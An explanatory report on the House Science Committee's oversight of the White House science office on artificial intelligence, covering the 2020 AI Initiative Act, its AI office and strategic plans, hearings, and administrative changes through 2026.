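# How the House Science Committee has overseen the White House science office on artificial intelligence

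## The science office, the committee and the law that binds them, 2016 to January 2021

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the committee) writes much of the law on civilian research and oversees the agencies that carry it out. One statute connects the two on artificial intelligence (AI), the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act), which began as a committee bill and became law in January 2021. By then OSTP had been coordinating AI research for more than four years because two presidents wanted it to. The 2020 Act requires OSTP's director to set up an AI office, and it requires a group of agencies that the director co-chairs to write a research plan and report to Congress each year on AI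 spending.

### OSTP, the NSTC and NITRD

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's earlier science advisory structure. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Blevins, 2023), describes a director whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director advises on science, helps the White House budget office review what agencies propose to spend on research, and helps the president coordinate federal research programmes. The office is small for that job. Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal 2023, while the federal research budget that its director presented to the committee in February 2020 came to $142.2 billion, nearly all of it for other agencies to spend.

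The director therefore works through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body created by a 1993 executive order to bring the agencies together. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of its committees and working groups and handle its administration, so an NSTC plan is largely an OSTP plan written with agency experts. The agencies may not follow it, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, some experts think the NSTC has too little authority over them.

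The NSTC coordinates computing research through its Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. NITRD staff and agency experts write the National AI R&D Strategic Plan (the strategic plan), which sets priorities for federal AI research. A temporary NITRD task force wrote the first edition in 2016. The 2019 update was assigned to NITRD's AI R&D Interagency Working Group, which consists of research programme managers and technical experts, according to OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). The working group reports to the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which is formally responsible for the plan. The subcommittee gets its tasks from the NSTC's Select Committee on AI, on which agency heads sit. The working group was still coordinating federal AI research when the NSTC's *National Artificial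 Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) came out.

### The committee's tools

The committee can legislate, hold hearings, write letters and put written questions to witnesses. In a full hearing each member gets five minutes with the witness, which leaves little time to follow up a vague answer. Members can ask more precise questions in writing afterwards, known as questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. The committee can send a letter at any time, but the recipient faces no penalty for not answering. The committee and its members can also request studies from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In February 2020 Representative Haley Stevens used a GAO study of scientific integrity at nine agencies to press OSTP's director about political interference in research.

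None of this gives the Science Committee much power over a White House office. OSTP's funding goes through the House Appropriations Committee, whose members questioned OSTP director Kelvin Droegemeier on 24 July 2019, seven months before the Science Committee did, according to the transcript in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2020* (2019). Privilege can be another obstacle. Some directors hold a second title, assistant to the president, which allows them to give confidential advice, and past administrations have claimed that close presidential advisers are immune from compelled testimony. Blevins notes that several congressional committees have rejected the claim, as has the only court to address it directly. Droegemeier did not hold the second title, but Arati Prabhakar, director from 2022, did.

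The committee's requests for information often meet a more ordinary obstacle than a privilege claim. At the February 2020 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Droegemeier for cost estimates for the ITER fusion project, which the Department of Energy had refused to send, and gave him a week to supply them. He promised to do everything he could to help but did not say when.

Legislation is the only tool on the list that creates a standing obligation. The committee did not use it for AI coordination until 2020, so before then the strategic plan was entirely up to the executive branch.

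### The 2016 plan and the 2019 update

In May 2016 the Obama administration announced a new National Science and Technology Council subcommittee on AI, and in June the subcommittee told NITRD to write a plan. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, co-chaired the task force that finished it by October. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and argued for directing it to areas that industry was unlikely to fund. The plan set out seven strategies and made two recommendations, to build a framework for implementing it and to study the AI research workforce. It also acknowledged that NITRD had no working group devoted to AI.

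The Trump administration kept the plan and ordered a revision in August 2018. NITRD's coordination office took public comments from 26 September to 26 October, according to NITRD (2018). It received nearly 50, and none asked for any of the seven strategies to be removed. Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy and later OSTP's director, co-chaired the Select Committee on AI with the heads of the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. He also signed the letter, dated 21 June 2019, that opens the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

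President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019, between the public comments and that letter. It launched the American AI Initiative, with directives on research investment, access to data and computing, technical standards, and training. The directive on research investment links the order to the plan. Under it, heads of agencies that fund research "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to their missions, and take that into account in their budget proposals for fiscal 2020 and after. The 2019 update specified which kinds of AI research to favour. Work on the update had begun six months before Trump signed the order, so the order gave it a presidential policy to support but did not prompt it.

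The drafters left the 2016 text almost untouched and put new material in shaded boxes above each strategy, with a warning that some of the older details might be out of date. The eight strategies, with the main shift in each, were:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research, with sustained funding for fundamental work both in machine learning and beyond it.
2. Develop methods for human-AI collaboration, now with more attention to the future of work.
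3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems, with a new emphasis on making them robust and trustworthy.
5. Develop shared public datasets and test environments, and widen access to them.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks, with added support for writing technical standards.
7. Better understand the AI research workforce. The update went further and called for advancing it, including people who work alongside AI systems.
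8. Expand public-private partnerships. This one was new. Many commenters had asked for closer work with industry, given how fast private AI research was growing, and the drafters extended the idea to universities and international allies.

The update provided little basis for holding an agency to account because it assigned no agency a particular task. The drafters deliberately limited it to research and left out regulation. Kratsios wrote in his letter that it "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments", and the text left detailed roadmaps for later. The Select Committee on AI did discuss ways of tracking implementation in November 2018, and NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* did document what agencies had been doing.

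### What members asked OSTP about AI

For most of this period, the committee discussed AI without OSTP present. Two of its subcommittees held a joint hearing on 26 June 2018, with witnesses from GAO, the AI company OpenAI and academia. The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) states that the purpose was to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and general AI. On 26 June 2019, five days after the date on Kratsios's letter, the full committee held a hearing on AI's societal and ethical implications. Nobody from OSTP was there to explain the new plan. COSSA, an association of social science societies, lists four witnesses in its summary, *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*: Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Georgia Tourassi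 of Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Droegemeier first appeared before the committee as director on 27 February 2020, to defend the president's budget request for fiscal 2021. Most questions in the House Science Committee's transcript, *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021), concern climate research, spending cuts and the security of American research against China. AI came up mainly as a budget item. The administration wanted to double non-defence spending on AI and quantum research by fiscal 2022. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the committee, supported the increases but pointed out that the National Science Foundation's total budget would still fall by 6.5 per cent because of larger cuts elsewhere in its budget. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the ranking minority member, praised the same proposals as bold.

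Johnson's sharpest question was why the administration would raise funding for AI while cutting science education, including a 36 per cent cut to education activities in the National Science Foundation's research account. Eight months earlier, the government had made workforce one of its eight AI priorities, so this was a fair test of whether the budget matched the plan, though Johnson cited OSTP's separate strategy for science education instead. Droegemeier answered that the government already spent about $2.9 billion a year on some 160 science education programmes and that the real problem was poor coordination among them.

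Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked directly what role OSTP had in mind for the Department of Energy in AI strategy. He thought the department was uniquely qualified to lead. Droegemeier talked about the Frontier supercomputer, cancer screening and coronavirus simulations. He then discussed a new one-year report on the American AI Initiative and OSTP's work on principles for regulating AI, for which he credited Kratsios, by then the country's chief technology officer. Weber called the answer "a long way of saying you're in favor of it", and Droegemeier replied, "I love it", but he never said what the department's role would be.

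Criticism of the members can easily be unfair, because they had no AI office to ask about, and OSTP owed them no report and had no deadline to meet. They could ask what the administration intended, but if the answer strayed from the question, they had no requirement to judge it against.

### How H.R. 6216 became law

Two weeks after that hearing, on 12 March 2020, Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Weber was one of four other original sponsors, and the six were evenly split between the parties (House Science Committee, 2020). *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (McLaughlin, 2020) put the cost at nearly $6.5 billion over five years. Most of the bill dealt with research, standards and education, but the committee's one-page summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence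 Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), put coordination first, through a formal interagency committee and a coordination office that OSTP would manage. Amazon's cloud business and the software trade group BSA endorsed the bill, as did the Computing Research Association (2020), which thanked the committee for consulting industry, universities and government while drafting it.

LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) shows no action on the separate bill after it was referred to the committee on the day of its introduction. Congress instead passed the legislation as part of the annual defence authorization act, which often includes bills that would struggle to get a vote of their own. It became Division E of Public Law 116-283 on 1 January 2021, and its provisions are now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, under *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. One chapter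 sets up an AI research programme at the Department of Energy, so Congress, rather than OSTP, answered Weber's question about the department's role.

### What the 2020 Act requires

Section 9411 requires the president to establish a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative with four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate research among civilian agencies, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The next two sections contain the enforceable detail.

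| Duty | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the AI office and appoint its director | OSTP director | None stated |
| Estimate the office's funding needs | OSTP director, with the agencies | Yearly, with the president's budget request |
| Set up the interagency committee | OSTP director, through the NSTC | None stated |
| Write the strategic plan | Interagency committee | 1 January 2023, then an update at least every three years |
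| Propose a joint AI budget | Interagency committee | Yearly, as part of the budget request |
| Report AI spending to Congress | Interagency committee | Within 90 days of each budget request, from fiscal 2022 |

Under section 9412 of the U.S. Code, OSTP's director must "establish or designate" a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (the Initiative Office) and appoint someone to run it. The word "designate" allows OSTP to give the name to an existing office. The Initiative Office must have "sufficient staff", but Congress set no number, and agencies may lend people to it. The Initiative Office's director is responsible for supporting the interagency committee and an outside advisory committee, serving as the government's point of contact on AI, holding regular public outreach, and sharing the Initiative's results among the agencies.

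Each year OSTP's director must send Congress an estimate of the funds the National AI Initiative Office needs, with an agreed summary of each agency's contribution. The estimate covers the office's own work, not federal AI research as a whole. The provision calls the office the "Initiative Coordination Office", a name that does not appear in the Act's definitions and is probably left over from drafting.

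**The strategic plan.** The remaining duties fall to the interagency committee, and the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, section 9413, sets them out. OSTP's director co-chairs it with a representative of the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy, in yearly rotation. Its plan must set "goals, priorities, and metrics", and the last of those words is the real advance on 2019. It must cover seven subjects:

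- which research areas need federal leadership
- long-term funding for interdisciplinary work
- ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions
- datasets
- computing facilities
- education and training
- a national network of AI research institutes

Most of these have a clear precedent in the 2019 update. Human-AI collaboration, technical standards and public-private partnerships are not on the list, but the drafters can still include them.

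The interagency committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget large and balanced enough to meet the plan's goals. The committee sends the proposal to the White House budget office as part of preparing the president's budget request, and Congress sees only what remains in that request.

The annual report to the committee must summarise the Initiative's budget for the current and preceding fiscal years, break down the spending and describe any AI institutes at six departments and agencies. Its deadline moves with the budget request, so a late request means a late report. The report goes to eight Senate committees and seven House committees. The House recipients are the Science Committee, the committees on Energy and Commerce, Transportation and Infrastructure, Armed Services, the Judiciary and Appropriations, and the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. No single committee is responsible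 for following up when the report fails to arrive.

The report also covers only money, so the interagency committee does not have to tell Congress in it whether agencies met the plan's metrics. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee is responsible for that review. The secretary of commerce appoints its members, who are outside experts, to advise the president and the Initiative Office.

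Congress attached no penalty to any of these duties. If OSTP leaves the office empty or lets the plan go out of date, the committee can respond only with hearings, letters and written questions, as it could before, though members can now cite a section number and a date. They can do so until 1 January 2031, when the Initiative ends unless Congress extends it, as some members have since tried to do.

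## The new AI office and the questions put to the Biden administration, 2021 to 2024

OSTP set up the Initiative Office in January 2021, less than three weeks after the 2020 Act became law and days before President Trump left office. The Act set no deadline for this, so OSTP could have left the job to the next administration. According to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*, the office's work was to include promoting research investment with industry and universities and supporting AI training for workers. The Biden administration inherited the harder duties of keeping the office staffed and helping produce a new strategic plan by 1 January 2023.

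### The Initiative Office's staff and work

Lynne Parker, the office's founding director, had co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 plan. The office opened days before Joe Biden became president, so she ran it almost entirely under him. Parker (2023) told a Senate committee that she had spent four years under two administrations at OSTP, where she was also deputy US chief technology officer. By May 2023 she was at the University of Tennessee, and she returned to OSTP in 2025.

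Her old post was vacant in April 2023, according to Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). The 2020 Act sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. By that April the office had a deputy director, Mark Latonero, a former Department of Commerce official. Cooper (2023) reported his appointment in *OSTP Names Mark Latonero National AI Initiative Office Deputy Director*.

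By the autumn the office had a director again. A staff list dated 2 October (OSTP, 2023) shows Wade Shen as both director and senior adviser to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. Of the nearly 140 people listed, only Shen and Latonero have the Initiative Office in their job titles. The real number was probably higher, because several people are listed only as "senior policy advisor", a title that the Initiative Office also gave its own staff. Ben Buchanan is listed as assistant director for cybersecurity and AI, with no mention of the Initiative Office. Congress could not have worked out from this list whether the office had the "sufficient staff" that the law requires.

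Tess deBlanc-Knowles spent more than two years at the office as a senior policy adviser before moving to the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's notice of her appointment credits her with overseeing the 2023 strategic plan and leading work on the first national strategy for privacy-enhancing technologies. She also co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource, a proposal to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. This was substantial work for a small office, and it fit the office's legal purpose of supporting coordination among research agencies.

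Prabhakar described a broader role in September 2023, saying the office's staff had been "extraordinarily busy mapping out the risks, the opportunities, and informing policy". The 2020 Act does not list general policy advice among the office's duties, but after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the White House needed people who understood the technology, and the Initiative Office already had some.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), the 26-member outside panel created by the 2020 Act, thought the Initiative Office lacked money. In its first report, in May 2023, the panel recommended 24 actions, including to "Fund NAIIO [the Initiative Office] to fully enact their mission" and to fill vacant AI posts in the White House (NAIAC, 2023). It also wanted a chief responsible AI officer and a new council on emerging technology. Nextgov quoted the panel's finding of "a lack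 of clarity on who is participating and leading" in federal AI work. This was a serious criticism because the Act had created the Initiative Office partly to give the government a single point of contact.

The gaps extended beyond the AI office. In the Congressional Research Service report *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Blevins and Roan (2023) found that Biden had nominated nobody for OSTP's four associate director posts, which require Senate confirmation. One of those posts can carry the title of chief technology officer, which NAIAC had asked him to fill immediately. Prabhakar had put deputy directors in charge of the policy teams instead. Blevins and Roan suggested that this arrangement might weaken congressional oversight, and they raised the possibility that limited resources were holding back the coordination of AI research. OSTP had long relied on staff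 on loan from agencies, fellows and temporary appointees from outside government, so a low budget did not necessarily mean a small staff, but it did make the staff less permanent.

Biden dealt with part of the leadership problem by creating a White House AI Council to coordinate AI policy across agencies. He established it through Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2024) prints the order alongside the 2020 Act. NAIAC (2024) counted the council among the results of its advice. The council's remit was wider than research, but a later president could revoke the order that created it, whereas only Congress can remove the requirement for an Initiative Office.

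### The Blueprint and the 17 questions

The committee's main dispute with OSTP in these years had little to do with staffing. In October 2022 OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidance for organisations that build or use automated systems. It has five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have privacy and some control over their data.
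- People should know when an automated system is in use and receive an explanation of its decisions.
- People should be able to turn to a human instead, where appropriate.

Three months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, was about to finish its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is also voluntary, but Congress had ordered it in the 2020 Act. Frank Lucas, a sponsor of the original bill, had just become the committee's chair and thought the White House was undercutting the law.

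His staff and the staff of James Comer, the new chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, had already spoken to OSTP in December 2022, according to Akin's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023). The two Republicans followed up with a letter to Prabhakar on 19 January 2023, according to Edwards's *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP* (2023). They wrote that the Blueprint contradicted NIST's framework on basic matters, including what AI is and what makes it trustworthy, and that OSTP was sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy".

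The two definitions do differ. NIST's covers a machine-based system that can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The Blueprint applies to "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, help make decisions, inform policy, collect data or interact with people, as FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* reported. A spreadsheet that ranks applications for housing would fit the Blueprint's wording, although few people would call it AI.

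Lucas and Comer also objected to how OSTP had written the document. They acknowledged that OSTP had collected input for a year, but NIST had held workshops and published several drafts for comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* makes a similar complaint under the heading "The Process Was Not Stakeholder Driven". Business groups had a self-interested reason to prefer NIST's approach, which left companies to decide how to manage their risks. But the procedures did differ, and the difference mattered more for a document that companies were supposed to put into practice.

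The letter contained 17 questions and asked for answers by 31 January. Edwards and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights* describe the main ones:

- Whom did OSTP work with, and did it coordinate with NIST and other agencies?
- Did it consult outside groups repeatedly as the text developed?
- What policy goals did it have in publishing the Blueprint?
- Did it intend to promote the document as a model for federal, state and local governments?

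The last question was the most important, because governments that copied the Blueprint into their own rules could turn voluntary advice into obligations. Nicole Foster, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the inconsistent definitions might not matter much while both documents were non-binding, but would matter a great deal once someone attached legal requirements or liability to them. An unnamed expert criticized the Blueprint for not distinguishing between companies that create AI systems and companies that deploy them, a distinction that affects who is liable when something goes wrong.

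OSTP first responded in public, when Alondra Nelson, a deputy director, spoke at the launch of NIST's framework on 26 January. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson* (2023), she thanked Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, by then the ranking member, for attending. She described the Blueprint and NIST's document as "complementary frameworks" and said that NIST had helped write the Blueprint and OSTP had contributed to NIST's work. She said the Blueprint dealt in detail with one kind of risk, the threat automated systems pose to people's rights, while NIST's framework covered AI risks in general.

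FedScoop obtained Prabhakar's written reply in the summer of 2023. According to its article *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*, published around the start of August, she had sent it "a few months" earlier, so it probably came well after the January deadline. She argued that the Blueprint could not contradict NIST's definition of AI because it does not define AI and instead covers the broader category of automated systems. She added that both documents protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate an AI system, and that OSTP and NIST had each consulted industry and civil society.

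This answered the charge of contradiction well, since two documents can cover different things without either being wrong. It answered the practical complaint less well. Lucas told FedScoop that discrepancies "can create confusion for industry", and knowing that the Blueprint had deliberately used a wider category would do little to help a company decide which guidance to follow. The dispute also had a limited legal basis, because the 2020 Act required NIST to write its framework but did not prohibit OSTP from publishing its own guidance.

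### The late strategic plan

When Lucas and Comer wrote to Prabhakar, the strategic plan required by law was 18 days overdue, but all 17 of their questions concerned the Blueprint.

The plan came out in May, about five months after the deadline and a month after Nextgov reported that the Initiative Office had no director. It kept the eight strategies of 2019, from long-term research funding to public-private partnerships, and added a ninth on international collaboration. The 2019 plan had mentioned foreign allies only within its strategy on partnerships. Prabhakar, in her written testimony (*Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*, 2023), presented the ninth strategy as the plan's new priority and credited the Initiative Office with developing the plan alongside the research agencies.

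The plan was five months late, missing the first fixed date that the 2020 Act had set for it. That is a modest delay by Washington's standards, and the 2019 edition was still available. But Lucas could easily have asked about the delay in the January letter.

He had another chance on 22 June 2023, when the full committee held a hearing on AI and the national interest. The witnesses listed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the printed transcript, were:

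| Witness | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a research institute |
| Shahin Farshchi | Lux Capital, an investment firm |
| Clement Delangue | Hugging Face, an AI company |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Harvard University |
| Dewey Murdick | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre |

None of the witnesses was an OSTP official. Matheny had co-chaired the 2016 planning task force with Parker, so he could explain how such a plan is developed, but he could not answer for the new plan. The committee had also left OSTP out of its AI hearing in June 2019.

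In their opening remarks, Lucas and Lofgren both praised the 2020 Act. Lucas pointed to the National Science Foundation's AI institutes, the Department of Energy's supercomputers and NIST's framework. Lofgren said federal science agencies had taken "significant steps" to carry out the law, and also singled out NIST. They focused mainly on research funding, the workforce, safety and competition with China, and Lofgren wanted to hear about copyright. These were reasonable subjects for a committee considering a new technology, but neither member mentioned OSTP, the Initiative Office or the strategic plan published the month before, so their remarks did not examine the coordination part of the committee's own law.

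### Prabhakar before Congress

The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability questioned Prabhakar before the Science Committee did. She appeared before one of its subcommittees on 14 September 2023, almost a year after the Senate confirmed her. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said it was Prabhakar's first testimony to Congress as director. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), contains several questions that the Science Committee might have asked.

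Mace began by asking how often Prabhakar had briefed the president on AI and what he had said. Prabhakar said she had briefed him "multiple times" but declined to repeat what Biden had told her in the Oval Office. Mace did not insist, so no claim of privilege was needed.

Mace then asked what role OSTP plays in AI policy, given that it is not a regulator. Prabhakar said that OSTP brings together the agencies that fund research and advises the White House and departments on how the technology is progressing, and that the Initiative Office does much of this work. Her answer was clearer than the one Kelvin Droegemeier gave in 2020, when Randy Weber asked him a similar question.

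Prabhakar was less clear about missed deadlines. A separate law, the AI in Government Act, required the White House budget office to consult OSTP and issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. The guidance was more than two years late. Mace asked why the process had stalled and when agencies could expect the guidance. Prabhakar said the budget office was treating it as a priority, and ended with "We will get there." Mace had about ten seconds left, so she could not press for a date. In her opening statement, Mace had cited Stanford University researchers who said "weak and inconsistent implementation" of AI laws threatened American innovation.

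Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, returned to the dispute over the Blueprint. Prabhakar called it "part one", a statement of values, and NIST's framework "part two", a first set of processes for managing risk. She told him that using the framework was "table stakes", the least an organisation should do. This was a better defence than her letter because she explained how an organisation might use the two documents together. She also admitted that nobody, in companies or in research, yet knew how to make AI systems reliably safe and effective. Langworthy said he would follow up in writing.

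Prabhakar came before the Science Committee on 15 February 2024, alongside officials from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Members had called her to discuss protecting American research from foreign governments, as the title of the House Science Committee's *Examining Federal Science Agency Actions to Secure the U.S. Science and Technology* (2024) shows. COSSA's *Science Committee Discuss Federal Agency Research Security Measures* describes a session about guarding universities against interference without encouraging discrimination. Her written *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2024) mentions AI only as the first in a list of eight fields in which China wants to lead the world. It does not mention the Initiative Office or the strategic plan, though she had by then been in charge of both for more than a year.

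### New bills and a task force

The committee preferred to legislate, and on 11 September 2024 it approved nine bipartisan AI bills. Several would give new work to the National Science Foundation or NIST, according to Axios. The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The National Science Foundation had been running it as a pilot since January, after planning that deBlanc-Knowles had helped lead from the Initiative Office. Another bill would amend the 2020 Act to create a centre for research on the safety and reliability of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Later versions of some of these bills returned to the committee in 2026.

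In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI delivered its report. Its leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu of California, both sat on the Science Committee. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), written for a hearing with Prabhakar's successor, cites the task force's work alongside the 2020 Act.

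## What happened to the AI office and the research plan from 2025

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, he inherited the AI office that his first administration had opened in its last days. The section of the U.S. Code that requires the office was still in force in April 2026, according to the copy in PolicyRisk's *§9412 National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*. It is much harder to trace what the administration has done with the office.

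### The Initiative Office

Lynne Parker, the Initiative Office's founding director, returned to OSTP in January 2025 as its principal deputy director. Her new job covered all of OSTP rather than just the AI office, and she has since left.

No public record names a current director of the Initiative Office or gives the size of its staff. In November 2026 OSTP listed its major reports and six numbered memoranda online, with nothing from or about the Initiative Office. This does not prove that OSTP closed the office, because it may have given the job to an existing team, as the 2020 Act allows, and someone may be director without a public title. But the office is supposed to be the main contact on federal AI activities, and it is hard for outsiders to contact an office with no visible director or web page.

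OSTP as a whole is small. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing charter, lists the equivalent of 24 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, on a flat budget of about $8 million. The staff figures count only people OSTP pays from its own appropriation, not staff on loan from agencies, so they cannot be compared with the nearly 140 names on the 2023 staff list.

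The budget does not show what the Initiative Office costs either, because Congress funds OSTP through a single account and rarely sets amounts for particular activities. The 2020 Act requires OSTP's director to give Congress a yearly estimate of the office's needs, which would supply the missing figure. OSTP does not appear to have published an estimate since Trump returned to the presidency, though the law does not require publication.

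### The annual spending report

Congress did get an annual report, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which came out in May 2026. Its opening page states that it "serves as the annual report to Congress" under the 2020 Act. It also serves as the yearly report that a 1991 law on high-performance computing requires. Combining the two is sensible because both cover spending on computing research by largely the same agencies.

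The report came too late for members to use its figures in deciding the 2026 budget. Trump had sent Congress his 2026 budget on 2 May 2025, so the 90-day deadline fell at the end of July, and the report came at least nine months after the deadline. By then Congress had passed 2026 appropriations for OSTP, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST, and the White House had published its 2027 request, which began the 90-day period for the next report.

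The figures themselves are interesting. NITRD separates programmes that are mainly about AI from the AI portion of other computing research:

| Federal AI research, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes mainly about AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI work within other programmes | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The president requested about a third less than agencies expected to spend in 2025. NSF's share would have fallen from about $890 million to $517 million. This seems inconsistent with the administration's talk of AI dominance. NITRD gives two reasons for the lower figures across its programmes: agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas, and they are looking for savings. The first may well be true, but then the request should be compared with the 2025 request, which the report omits.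 Actual AI spending in 2026 is probably higher than the figure in the last column, because Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion in total, more than twice what the president wants for 2027.

The report is thinnest on the AI research institutes. The 2020 Act requires a description of them, and NITRD promises "reporting on progress" in setting them up, but the report gives only one sentence with a link to NSF's website. NITRD also dates the Act to 2021 and cites Title 14 of the U.S. Code, which governs the Coast Guard, instead of Title 15. The errors are small, but they don't suggest that anyone checked the report closely against the statute.

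### The bodies around the office

NITRD's coordination office is still working. It supports the agencies day to day, and its listed functions include preparing the annual budget supplement. NITRD was still posting news of AI funding opportunities in April 2026. Kirk Dohne, a former NIST manager, became the office's acting director in December 2024, according to NITRD's *Kirk Dohne*. That page dates from early 2025, and no later record of the office's leadership or staffing is readily available.

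The interagency committee is harder to find. OSTP's web page *National Science and Technology Council* includes AI among the NSTC's subjects but lists none of its committees. The 2020 Act assigns the annual report to the interagency committee, but the May 2026 report came from the NSTC's subcommittee on NITRD. OSTP, NSF and the departments of Energy and Commerce all belong to that subcommittee, so many of the right agencies may be doing the work under a different name. There is no public sign of the coordinated AI budget proposal that the interagency committee is supposed to prepare, though it might never be made public.

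The National AI Advisory Committee, the outside panel that had once asked for more money for the Initiative Office, still formally exists, but its last recorded activity was on 28 January 2025, eight days into the new administration. Members voted that day to approve draft advice for Trump's team on ten areas of AI policy, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026, shows no scheduled meetings and directs requests for a list of members to an email address. NIST still accepts nominations and says members may be asked for advice on the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025.

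The administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, according to a *Nature* analysis cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The Commerce Department's *Federal advisory committees* marks several of the department's panels as terminated but not this one, so it would be wrong to call it abolished. Still, if the panel is not meeting, nobody outside government is carrying out the review that the 2020 Act assigns to it.

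### Who coordinated AI policy instead

Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 called for an AI action plan within 180 days. According to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile, it assigned the plan to the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. Michael Kratsios, confirmed as OSTP's director that March, is also the science adviser. David Sacks, an investor, held the AI and crypto post.

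OSTP and NITRD's coordination office handled the public comments. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) reports 10,068 relevant responses. The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. OSTP led its development and would oversee its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan covers much more than research, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

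OSTP also coordinates through the budget. In September 2025 Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies a memo that put AI and quantum computing at the top of their research priorities for fiscal 2027, as Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported. A similar memo followed for 2028. This resembles the joint AI budget in the 2020 Act, but a list of priorities does not show whether the agencies' combined requests are enough to fund them.

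The arrangement has already changed twice. Sacks left in March 2026 after using up the 130 days a part-time adviser may serve, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "AI". On 4 October he announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) names three other members, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but not Kratsios. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so OSTP may no longer be the main coordinator of AI policy, although it still leads the NSTC.

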